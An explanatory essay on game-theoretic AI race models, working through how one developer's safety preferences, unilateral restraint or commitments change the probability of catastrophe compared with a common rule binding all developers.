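# What AI race models imply about the effect of one developer's safety preferences

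## What a race model is and how it measures one developer's effect

An AI race model is a mathematical model in which developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, compete to reach powerful AI first, and each can go faster by spending less on safety. Economists have modelled patent races since the late 1970s using game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. AI race models add the possibility of a disaster that ruins every competitor, including the careful ones.

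On November 30, 2026, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend) (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay did not bind Anthropic's rivals, so it might make a disaster less likely, merely give competitors time to catch up, or change what they do next.

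Race models are a way of reasoning about the effect of one developer's safety preferences. Modellers choose the inputs to show a mechanism, so the resulting percentages are not estimates of real risk.

### The parts of a race model

A race model first defines the players and the choices open to them. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), so each can watch the other and react. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each developer makes a single choice, the share of its computing power that goes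 to capability research.

A payoff is the number that a player tries to make as large as possible. Gan's developers have this one:

$$U_n = e^{-H}\, e^{-rT_n}\,(\Pi p_n + B)$$

The term $e^{-H}$ is the chance that no catastrophe happens. $T_n$ is the number of months developer $n$ takes to finish, and $r$ is the rate at which it discounts future money. $B$ is what its business is worth if everyone survives, $\Pi$ is the prize, and $p_n$ is its chance of winning. In Gan's baseline, going faster brings the money sooner and raises the chance of winning the prize, but it also raises $H$, the accumulated danger.

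The prize is the gain that goes to whoever arrives first or leads, and modellers disagree about how decisive it is. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner. In Gan's baseline, a developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize with a probability of only 55 percent, compared with one third if all three were level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits at every moment rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and there is no finishing line. All of these models rely heavily on the assumption that being faster is an advantage. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that companies that enter a market late can sometimes do better by learning from the front-runner's research, and that developers have less reason to skimp on safety where being first is worth little.

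The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe arrives, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, unlike probabilities. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe that year is $1 - e^{-0.12}$, or about 11 percent.

A best response is the choice that serves a player best, given what the others do. In an equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing course alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest how teams might reach one: each cuts its safety a little, sees the others do the same, and cuts again until no further cut is worth it. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Gan tunes the illustrative baseline so that three racing developers each put half their computing power into research and together face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. All three would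 do better if they slowed down together, but none gains by slowing down alone. Some games have both a fast equilibrium and a slow one, and the players' expectations of each other help determine which one they reach.

### Caring, slowing down and promising

A safety preference is how much speed, profit or position a developer will give up to lower the chance of disaster. Models represent it in different ways. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) represents it as a belief that any given cut in risk takes more investment than a less cautious player thinks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care only about their own profits, which a disaster would end permanently. Fudenberg and Koh add that a slow pace would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about some of society's losses.

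Restraint is the act of going slower, or spending more on safety, than self-interest in the race would dictate. A profit-maximizing firm that pauses because a disaster would wipe out its own earnings is not showing restraint, because pausing is its best response. People can also care a great deal about safety and show no restraint. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, define a company as cooperating if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, whatever its reasons. As a worst case, they mostly treat companies as if they were motivated only by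 profit, though they say they do not find that plausible.

A commitment is a promise about future restraint. It is credible if rivals believe it because breaking it would be visible, damaging to the developer, or impossible. A developer that delays one training run shows restraint but makes no promise about the next run. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive unilaterally committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, but argued that limits on the speed of progress needed coordination across the industry (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The evaluators were there partly so that others could check any later promise to go slowly.

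Gan calculates what happens when one developer "commits" to a low research share, assuming that the developer keeps to that share and that its rivals know this. Without that assumption, the developer would gain by speeding up again.

### Three ways one developer's caution can matter

The *direct effect* is the plainest. A developer that slows down or spends more on safety makes its own systems less dangerous.

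The *response effect* is the change in what rivals choose. If rivals slow down because you slow down, economists call your choices strategic complements. For example, once the front rows at a concert sit, the rows behind can sit too. If rivals speed up because you slow down, the choices are strategic substitutes. For example, if one fishing boat stays in harbour, the fish are easier to catch and the other boats stay out longer.

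Complements can lower safety as well as raise it. In the race to the bottom that Askell and colleagues describe, one company cuts its safety spending to move up the ranking, which pushes its rivals down and gives each of them a reason to cut too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the same link raising safety in a "Race to the Top". Recruits who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. The evidence is a chief executive's own recollection, and the mechanism runs through hiring and reputation, which most race models leave out.

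It is much more doubtful that rivals would match an outright pause. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a three-month pause, open to outside checks, would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow. It concedes that Meta, xAI and Chinese developers might not, but considers the risk of their catching up in that time low. One commenter gave the plan a "very low chance of cascading into a global pause". In Gan's model, rivals may either slow down or speed up in response to a small act of restraint, depending on how many developers are racing and how large the prize is relative to what else each has at stake.

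The *winner effect* is the change in who is likely to win or lead. Anthropic, quoted in the law and security publication Lawfare, has raised it as an objection, saying a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is". *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that new safety methods can have the same effect. Cautious developers adopt the methods and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them. The post argues that the lead then passes to a more reckless developer, because capable developers improve faster than weaker ones. This assumes that safety methods slow development and that no regulator makes everyone use them.

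In the model that Armstrong and colleagues use, a developer's score is its capability minus its safety level, the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level. One developer's extra caution can therefore lower or raise the danger. In an invented example, a careful developer has capability 0.9 and safety 0.5, and its rival has capability 0.7 and safety 0.4. The careful developer wins by 0.4 to 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If it raises its safety to 0.55 and the rival changes nothing, it still wins, by 0.35 to 0.3, and the danger falls to 45 percent. If it instead raises its safety to 0.7, its score drops to 0.2, the rival wins, and the danger rises to 60 percent.

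A developer's caution is *competed away* when the response effect or the winner effect cancels some or all of the direct effect. The cancellation can also exceed the direct effect, as in the invented race, so that the total effect has the opposite sign.

### Measuring one developer against a common rule

A fall of so many percentage points is hard to judge without something to hold it against. Gan compares one developer's restraint with a common rule, meaning one limit on speed or research that binds every developer equally. If $P_{\text{race}}$ is the probability of catastrophe when all developers race, $P_{\text{alone}}$ the probability when one holds back and the others respond as suits them, and $P_{\text{rule}}$ the probability when the same limit binds all of them, the yardstick is

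$$\frac{P_{\text{race}} - P_{\text{alone}}}{P_{\text{race}} - P_{\text{rule}}}$$

A value of 100 percent means that one developer alone achieves as much as the rule would. Zero means the developer achieves nothing, and a negative value means the developer makes things worse.

Gan's scenario covers a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing developers get through it in 18 months. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe on that path comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. One developer then cuts its research, to one of three levels:

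| Restrained developer's research share | Share its two rivals then choose | Catastrophe probability, one restrained | Catastrophe probability, common rule | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The 0.06 percent in the top row, an almost complete stop, is the share that would serve the three developers best if they all had to use the same one.

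Each developer contributes a third of the industry's hazard in Gan's model, so the direct effect of one developer's restraint on hazard is a third of the common rule's effect. Had the rivals stayed at 50 percent research, the restrained developer would have lowered the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.94, a third of the way to the common rule's 0.06. The probability of catastrophe would have fallen only from 75 to 61 percent, which is 20 percent of the reduction the rule achieves, because when danger is this high the other two developers are still quite likely to cause the disaster. The rivals do slow down, from 50 to 35 percent research, and this response effect accounts for the rest of the 27 percent.

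Gan also runs the model with a lower chance of catastrophe for racing developers, 25 percent. The same calculation then puts one developer's direct effect at about 31 percent of the common rule's gain, a larger share than in the riskier scenario.

In Gan's figures, a catastrophe from any developer's systems destroys everyone's stake, so the danger depends on what all three developers do, not on which one comes out ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the most capable firm is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate as safety research advances. Slowing a trailing firm does not reduce the current danger. If the leader pauses, the danger falls as safety research catches up, but only until the follower overtakes the leader.

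Under Armstrong and colleagues' rule that only the winner's safety counts, the yardstick can take almost any value. In the invented race above, the developer that raised its safety to 0.55 cut the danger to 45 percent. Holding both developers to 0.55 would have had the same effect, so the developer's change scores 100 percent. Holding both to 0.7 would have left the careful developer in front and cut the danger to 30 percent. When that developer went to 0.7 alone, the danger rose to 60 percent, so that change scores minus 50 percent.

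## The basic model: cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* is the simplest of the race models, and several later ones extend it. Armstrong and colleagues published it as a technical report of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2013 and in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Its percentages are illustrations, not estimates.

### The rules

Armstrong and colleagues model a race between $n$ teams. Each team has a capability $c$, which represents its talent, money and other resources, and a safety level $s$. They draw $c$ at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$ (mu), with every value equally likely. The team with the highest score, $c - s$, wins, and its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

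The maximum skill $\mu$ determines how much cutting safety matters relative to skill. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If $\mu$ is 1, that equals the gap in skill between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If $\mu$ is 4, it equals only a quarter of that gap, so skill counts for more.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works. The number $e$ is enmity, which runs from 0 to 1. At $e = 0.4$, as Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain it, a rival's success is 40 percent as bad as a disaster. At $e = 1$ the two are equally bad. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. A team's expected payoff is therefore

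$$u = \begin{cases} s & \text{if it wins} \\ (1-e)\,s_{\text{top}} & \text{if it loses} \end{cases}$$

where $s_{\text{top}}$ is the winner's safety level.

Enmity sounds like ill will, but it also depends on how bad a disaster seems. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two rival states that get 1 for winning safely, $1 - W$ for losing safely and $-C$ if either loses control of its AI. They present their freedom to set $C$ above 1 as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues. But adding one number to every payoff, or dividing every payoff by one positive number, changes nobody's choices. Adding $C$ and dividing by $1 + C$ turns their payoffs into the ones above, with

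$$e = \frac{W}{1+C}$$

Suppose that losing safely is worth nothing ($W = 1$). If a disaster is as bad as a safe win is good, enmity is 0.5. If it is nine times as bad, enmity is 0.1. So a team that fears disaster more has lower enmity in this model, even if it likes its rivals no better. A safety preference can enter the model only through enmity.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

In one version of the model, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

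All the teams are then in the same position. In equilibrium they choose the same safety level $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. To find $s$, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$.

The cut helps only if the team was just behind its best rival. This has probability $\varepsilon/\mu$, regardless of the number of teams. Winning is worth $s$ to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth $(1-e)s$, so moving from second place to first is worth $es$. The expected gain is therefore $\varepsilon es/\mu$.

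The cut hurts only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability $1/n$. In that case it adds $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster, so the expected loss is $\varepsilon/n$. In equilibrium the gain and the loss balance:

$$\frac{es}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance is 80 percent. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because cutting safety hurts a team only if it wins, and each team wins less often when there are more of them. Since every team cuts safety by the same amount, the most capable one wins, just as it would if all of them took full precautions.

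### When everyone knows every capability

Now suppose that all capabilities are public. Let $\Delta$ (delta) be the leader's lead in capability over the runner-up, and let the leader's safety be $s$. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its own safety below $s - \Delta$, so overtaking is worth just under $s - \Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The runner-up therefore overtakes if

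$$s - \Delta > (1-e)s, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader can set its safety as high as $\Delta/e$, its lead divided by enmity, and still win. Going lower would only add danger, so it chooses that level, or 1 if its lead is larger than enmity.

In the invented race between developers with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the lead is 0.2. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.3 to the runner-up, compared with 0.25 if the leader won, so it would overtake.

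*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), whose model contains this one as a limiting case, also derives the runner-up's safety level. It is $1 - e$ times the leader's, which is 0.2 here. Both teams then have a score of 0.5, so the leader would fall behind if it were any more cautious.

For a given level of enmity, the leader's safety depends only on the size of its lead, not on how capable the teams are. As the lead shrinks to zero, so does the leader's safety. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.01 means a 99 percent chance of disaster.

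The overall danger follows from the average lead. When $n$ capabilities fall at random between 0 and $\mu$, the gap between the top two averages $\mu/(n+1)$. As long as $\mu$ is no larger than $e$, the probability of disaster is

$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}$$

For larger $\mu$, a correction of $(\mu - e)^{n+1}/\big(e(n+1)\mu^n\big)$ has to be added, because in some races the lead exceeds enmity and the leader's safety cannot rise above 1. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, two teams are on average a third apart and the chance of disaster is 67 percent. With five teams, the leader is on average a sixth ahead of the second team and the chance of disaster is 83 percent.

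### When each team knows only its own capability

Between these two cases lies private information. A team with capability $x$ then chooses

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{en - e + 1}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take fewer precautions, because they will probably lose otherwise, and because the extra danger only matters in the unlikely event that they win.

With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, the chance of disaster is again 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five, so private knowledge is as dangerous as public knowledge and more dangerous than ignorance. This is because weaker teams cut safety more, which bunches the scores together. With two teams, a team of capability $x$ chooses a safety of $x/2$, which leaves it with a score of $x/2$. Scores therefore span half the range that capabilities do, and cutting safety by 0.01 now moves a team past rivals up to 0.02 more capable. Only the strongest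 possible team chooses a safety of 0.5, the level both teams chose under ignorance.

Putting other inputs into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these probabilities of disaster:

| $\mu$ | Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
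| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

Armstrong and colleagues named this result "the curse of too much information" and wrote in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know. The table supports a weaker claim. Ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and $\mu$ is small. When $\mu$ is large, private knowledge is safer, because a team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Under public knowledge, a strong leader cuts its safety if it has even one close rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that the ranking of private and public knowledge also depends on how reliably the higher score wins.

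Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams might share more knowledge where enmity and $\mu$ are low and keep it to themselves elsewhere. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement would need.

Lower enmity reduces the danger in all three conditions, but does not remove it under private information. With two teams and $\mu = 1$, the chance of disaster is still about a third when enmity is close to zero and the teams hardly care who wins. Even then, a strong team skimps on safety because otherwise it would lose to a weaker team that takes even fewer precautions.

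### When five teams are safer than two

The last two rows of the table are an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. With private information, $\mu = 4$ and an enmity of 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues explain in a footnote that only weak teams take risks under private information, and that the more teams there are, the less likely the winner is to be weak. That is true for any fixed definition of "weak", but the capability at which a team takes full precautions rises with the number of teams. It is $en - e + 1$, which is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. The winner falls below this threshold more often with five teams, in 24 percent of races against 14 percent with two. But it falls short by less, because the best of five teams is usually close to the top of whatever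 range they all fall in. The average risk of disaster in those races is one in six with five teams and one in three with two, so the overall risk is slightly lower with five teams, at about 4 percent against 4.7 percent.

At this enmity, five teams are safer than two only when $\mu$ is above about 3.8, where the danger is already only about 5 percent. If capabilities are public instead, going from two teams to five raises the danger from 12 to 27 percent.

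### What the results depend on

The collapse of safety between level teams depends on the premise that the higher score wins for certain, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck in. In their version, team $i$ with score $k_i$ beats team $j$ with probability

$$\frac{\exp(m k_i)}{\exp(m k_i) + \exp(m k_j)}$$

where $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. At $m = 10$, a score that is 0.1 higher wins 73 percent of the time. Working through the choice of two level teams with public capabilities gives each a safety of $2/(me)$, which is 0.2 at an enmity of 1. That is still a dangerous race, but no longer certain ruin.

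Because the original model has a single winner, it also counts only that team's precautions, which makes it too optimistic. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption too, by counting the loser's safety as part of the total, which fits a case where the loser also runs risky tests. When both teams' safety counts equally, two ignorant teams with $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$ each halve their precautions, from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent. A cut now adds only half as much risk to the team's own victory, and the team does not care about the added risk to its rival's.

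Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first country to build human-level AI could completely dominate the others. If they are right, coming second is less bad and enmity is lower, so every formula above gives a safer race. Bova and colleagues show that an agreement to give away part of the winnings makes the race safer in the same way.

The teams also choose only once and simultaneously, so nobody can reward a careful rival or punish a reckless one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can watch each other and react, mutual pacing can be an equilibrium. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the basic model, doubts that teams become more dangerous by learning about their own progress, because a developer's spending on safety may rise sharply if its leaders come to believe that their current work threatens human survival. This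 is a good objection, because a team in the model learns only how capable it is and never learns anything new about how dangerous the technology is, which is what would make real developers more careful.

Full safety is harder to sustain when states can choose safety on a sliding scale. Roussel and colleagues allow only two options, a full pause or a race with a 15 percent chance of disaster. If two states are level, $W = 1$ and luck plays the same part as at $m = 10$, each will stick to a joint pause once the loss from a disaster is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. On a sliding scale with the same inputs, full safety on both sides holds only once that loss is 4 times the value of a safe win. The threshold is higher because small cuts in safety raise the chance of winning the most per unit of danger, and the two-option model doesn't allow them.

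Every result depends on the premise that safety slows a team down. In the model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If it lowered the score by only half a unit, the effect on the race would be the same as doubling $\mu$. For two teams with public capabilities, starting from $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, the chance of disaster would fall from 67 to 42 percent. If safety didn't lower the score at all, every team would take full precautions.

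Some safety work does seem to sacrifice little performance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to a model's training data improved its alignment with only a marginal effect on its general capabilities. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes that safety spending does not make a model less useful, and finds that competition can then lead firms that build products on the model to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. But the paper covers errors such as toxic output and bad advice, and explicitly leaves out catastrophes. Even if such errors can be fixed with little loss of performance, that is weak evidence that the same is true of precautions against a catastrophe.

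The assumption most relevant to one developer's caution is that all teams have the same enmity, so the published model contains no individually cautious team. Armstrong and colleagues mention letting enmity differ only as a possible refinement. Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how much they fear a disaster, and find that the race becomes safer, or at least no more dangerous, as the average fear rises. They also find that a state that fears disaster more takes fewer precautions when racing a reckless rival than when racing one like itself.

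When capabilities are public and only one of two teams becomes more cautious, the effect depends on which team it is. The leader's safety, $\Delta/e$, depends on whether the runner-up would choose to overtake, so $e$ is the runner-up's enmity. The leader's own enmity doesn't matter. When the scores are level, the leader's safety is higher than the runner-up's by exactly its lead, so even a leader that did not mind losing would want to win, to keep the less careful team from building the AI. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and both teams have an enmity of 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader comes to fear disaster more and its enmity falls to 0.25, the chance of disaster stays at 60 percent. If the runner-up's enmity falls to 0.25 instead, the leader can raise its safety to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. This result does not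 cover a team that commits to full safety whatever its rivals do, because that team is no longer choosing its best response.

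## Why fear of a shared catastrophe may not slow a developer

In these models, a disaster ruins the developer that causes it along with everyone else, so we might expect developers to be careful for their own sake. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and its online companion page, *Making Sense of the Death Race*, makes this point about developers: "If everyone dies, they die too."

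The argument that fear of a shared catastrophe will slow a developer assumes that the developer believes in the danger, that holding back makes the developer itself safer, and that it values this extra safety more than what it loses by being slow. Race models also assume the first, but they give reasons to doubt the other two.

### Whether developers believe in the danger

Many leaders of AI developers say they fear a shared catastrophe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilization at 10 to 25 percent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that racing "at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

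*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* questions how deeply AI developers believe in the danger they describe. Bridge engineers aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, whereas AI researchers have grown used to discussing double-digit percentage odds of catastrophe, and some executives may never have pictured the disaster they talk about. If this guess about their psychology is right, developers might slow down once the danger felt real to them. In an economic model by Tan and Gan, however, developers know the danger, account for it correctly and race anyway.

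### Whether holding back makes the developer safer

An OpenAI engineer might reason that if they quit, OpenAI would carry on, and that if OpenAI shut down, Google would carry on. Quitting would cost them a large salary and barely change the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025, revised May 2026) models this reasoning.

Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The AI is worth $V$ if it is safe, which has probability $q$, and $q$ rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, each player loses $D$. The leader pays a cost $I$ to deploy, and the follower gets a share $S$ of the AI's value. Their expected payoffs are

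$$\text{leader} = (1-S)\,qV - (1-q)D - I$$

$$\text{follower} = S\,qV - (1-q)D$$

The expected loss from disaster, $(1-q)D$, is the same in both lines. Subtracting one from the other leaves the advantage of going first:

$$(1-2S)\,qV - I$$

The loss $D$ cancels out of the comparison between going first and going second, so the size of the disaster does not affect the choice. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

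Some invented numbers show what follows. Let the AI be worth 60, with a 50 percent chance of being safe. Deploying costs 10, a disaster costs each player 100, and the follower gets nothing if all goes well. The leader can expect $30 - 50 - 10 = -30$ and the follower $-50$. Deploying is a losing bet, but it loses less than letting the rival deploy. Doubling the cost of a disaster changes both payoffs by the same amount:

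| Loss from a disaster | Going first | Going second | Advantage of going first | Going first beats going second if the AI is worth over | Deploying breaks even if the AI is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −30 | −50 | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| 200 | −80 | −100 | 20 | 20 | 220 |

Players deploy at values between those in the last two columns, even though they expect to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens it by raising the break-even value but not the value at which players start to race. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the same reasoning to Washington and Beijing, for which the risk of extinction becomes a "cost of doing business".

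Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not strike can expect to survive. Fear of a disaster deters a player when holding back would avoid it. If the follower in the example got 0 instead of −50, going first would be worthwhile only above a value of 120, and a worse disaster would raise that threshold.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a disaster short of extinction, would not slow the race. This prediction is too strong even within the model, because only the size of the loss cancels out, while the probability $q$ still affects the advantage of going first. If a warning shot convinced both players that their AI had a 25 percent chance of being safe instead of 50, they would start to race only at a value of 40 instead of 20, since the leader would be less likely to collect the prize.

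The more important assumption is that if one player waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous AI. If neither deployed, each would get 0 rather than −30, so a player that was sure its rival would wait would also wait, as long as the AI was worth less than 120. Tan accepts a version of this point, which is that a player that could verify that its rival was far from deployment would go back to weighing costs and benefits in the ordinary way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can see each other stop. In this model, a high enough hazard makes each firm want to stop if its rival does.

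The loss from a disaster also does not cancel out completely in the model of Roussel and colleagues, described in the previous section. A state that pauses might still win, and its AI would then be safe, so pausing lowers the chance of disaster. If the state thinks a disaster would be bad enough, it will pause even while its rival races.

Private liability works by putting a cost on the leader that the follower does not share. Tan proposes that a developer hand over a large deposit before it deploys, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The penalty cannot wait for the catastrophe, because nobody would be left to collect it. With a deposit of $P$ and no share for the follower, going first pays only above

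$$\frac{I + (1-q)P}{q}$$

In the example, a deposit of 200 raises this value from 20 to 220. At 220 the two players together break even, because they lose 200 in total in a disaster. Tan's general rule is that the deposit should be twice what one player would lose. This rule assumes that the leader forfeits the deposit only if its AI turns out to be unsafe. If the leader always forfeited the deposit for deploying without a certificate, a deposit of 100 would be enough in this example.

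Tan concedes that no developer could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller deposit would still delay deployment somewhat, and the deposit rule is more practical for disasters that people survive. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme that would use part of the gains from the race to fund faster safety research. That would narrow the suicide region by making the AI safer rather than by making developers wait.

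### Whether the extra safety is worth the lost ground

Even a developer that can make itself safer may not find it worthwhile. Most of the harm from human extinction falls on other people, as AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) points out. Its example is a person deciding whether to deploy a model that has a 1 percent chance of being the one that ends humanity. If cancelling the project meant losing a tenth of what their career is worth to them, they would cancel only if they valued humanity's future at more than ten times their career.

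Gan puts the same trade-off into a race. A developer that slows down does make itself safer, because it creates a third of the danger. Using a model of a given capability is dangerous for as long as the use continues, and training a stronger one is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research lowers both dangers. With the numbers Gan chose for the race model, a year of this research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

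Developers who delay therefore know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer at that level. With Gan's numbers, the gain in knowledge outweighs the longer exposure to risk. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure, and developers would not slow down even under a common rule.

A racing developer accepts one more month of delay only if

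$$\text{hazard saved} \;\ge\; Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

The left side is the fall in the industry's total hazard if every developer took the extra month. $N$ is the number of developers, here 3. The discount rate $r$ is 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year. The contest sensitivity $\kappa$ (kappa) measures how much arriving early helps a developer win the prize. At the calibrated value of 0.075, each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. $\pi$ is the prize as a share of everything the developers have at stake, and Gan sets it at one half.

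The formula follows from the costs and benefits of a month's delay for one developer. In a level race, the money arrives a month later, which costs the developer 0.25 percent of its stake. Its chance of winning the prize also falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent. This reduces its expected prize, which is half its stake, by a twentieth, so it loses another 2.5 percent of the stake. The total cost is 2.75 percent.

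The developer runs only one of the three projects, so its delay avoids a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would avoid. It breaks even when its own delay avoids a hazard of 2.75 percent, which means a delay by all three would have to avoid about 8.3 percent. At that point, a one-month delay by the developer lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 74.3 percent, and a one-month delay by all three lowers it to 72.8 percent.

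Gan divides the 8.3 percent threshold for taking one more month into 0.25 for discounting, 0.50 for the hazard externality (the danger a developer creates for others and ignores) and 7.5 for the contest over the prize. A common rule removes the last two parts, because it counts the whole hazard and no developer loses ground. One more month is then worth taking if it saves just 0.25 percent, 33 times less than before. The common rule would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to 69.

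Gan infers the size of the contest part. He assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into research, calculates that a month of delay would then save 8.3 percent, and sets $\kappa$ to account for whatever discounting and the externality leave unexplained. The 18 months and the 75 percent are both examples from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The calculation shows that an impatient developer that ignores the harm to others would not race this fast without a prize to win, but not how strong the real contest is. The hurdle also rises with the number of developers.

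### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Splitting the hurdle into its parts understates the effect of the externality, which also magnifies the effect of the contest. A developer that delays loses only 2.5 percent a month through the contest for the prize, but this loss adds 7.5 percentage points to the hurdle because the developer counts only a third of the hazard.

Gan therefore removes the two forces one at a time. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent when developers race and about 6 percent under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. Without the contest, so that speed no longer helps to win the prize, developers put only 0.33 percent of their computing power into research and the chance falls to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap.

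If instead the contest stays but each developer counts all the hazard its own research creates, the hurdle falls to 2.75 percent, research falls to 3.1 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 33 percent. The contest then explains only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes can be made, the contest accounts for 65 percent.

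The split also depends on how dangerous the race is. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, again choosing $\kappa$ so that developers put half their computing power into research:

| | Riskier race | Less risky race |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, racing | 75% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe, common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Hurdle for a racing developer | 8.3% | 1.7% |
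| Contest's share of the gap, removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the gap, removing the externality first | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

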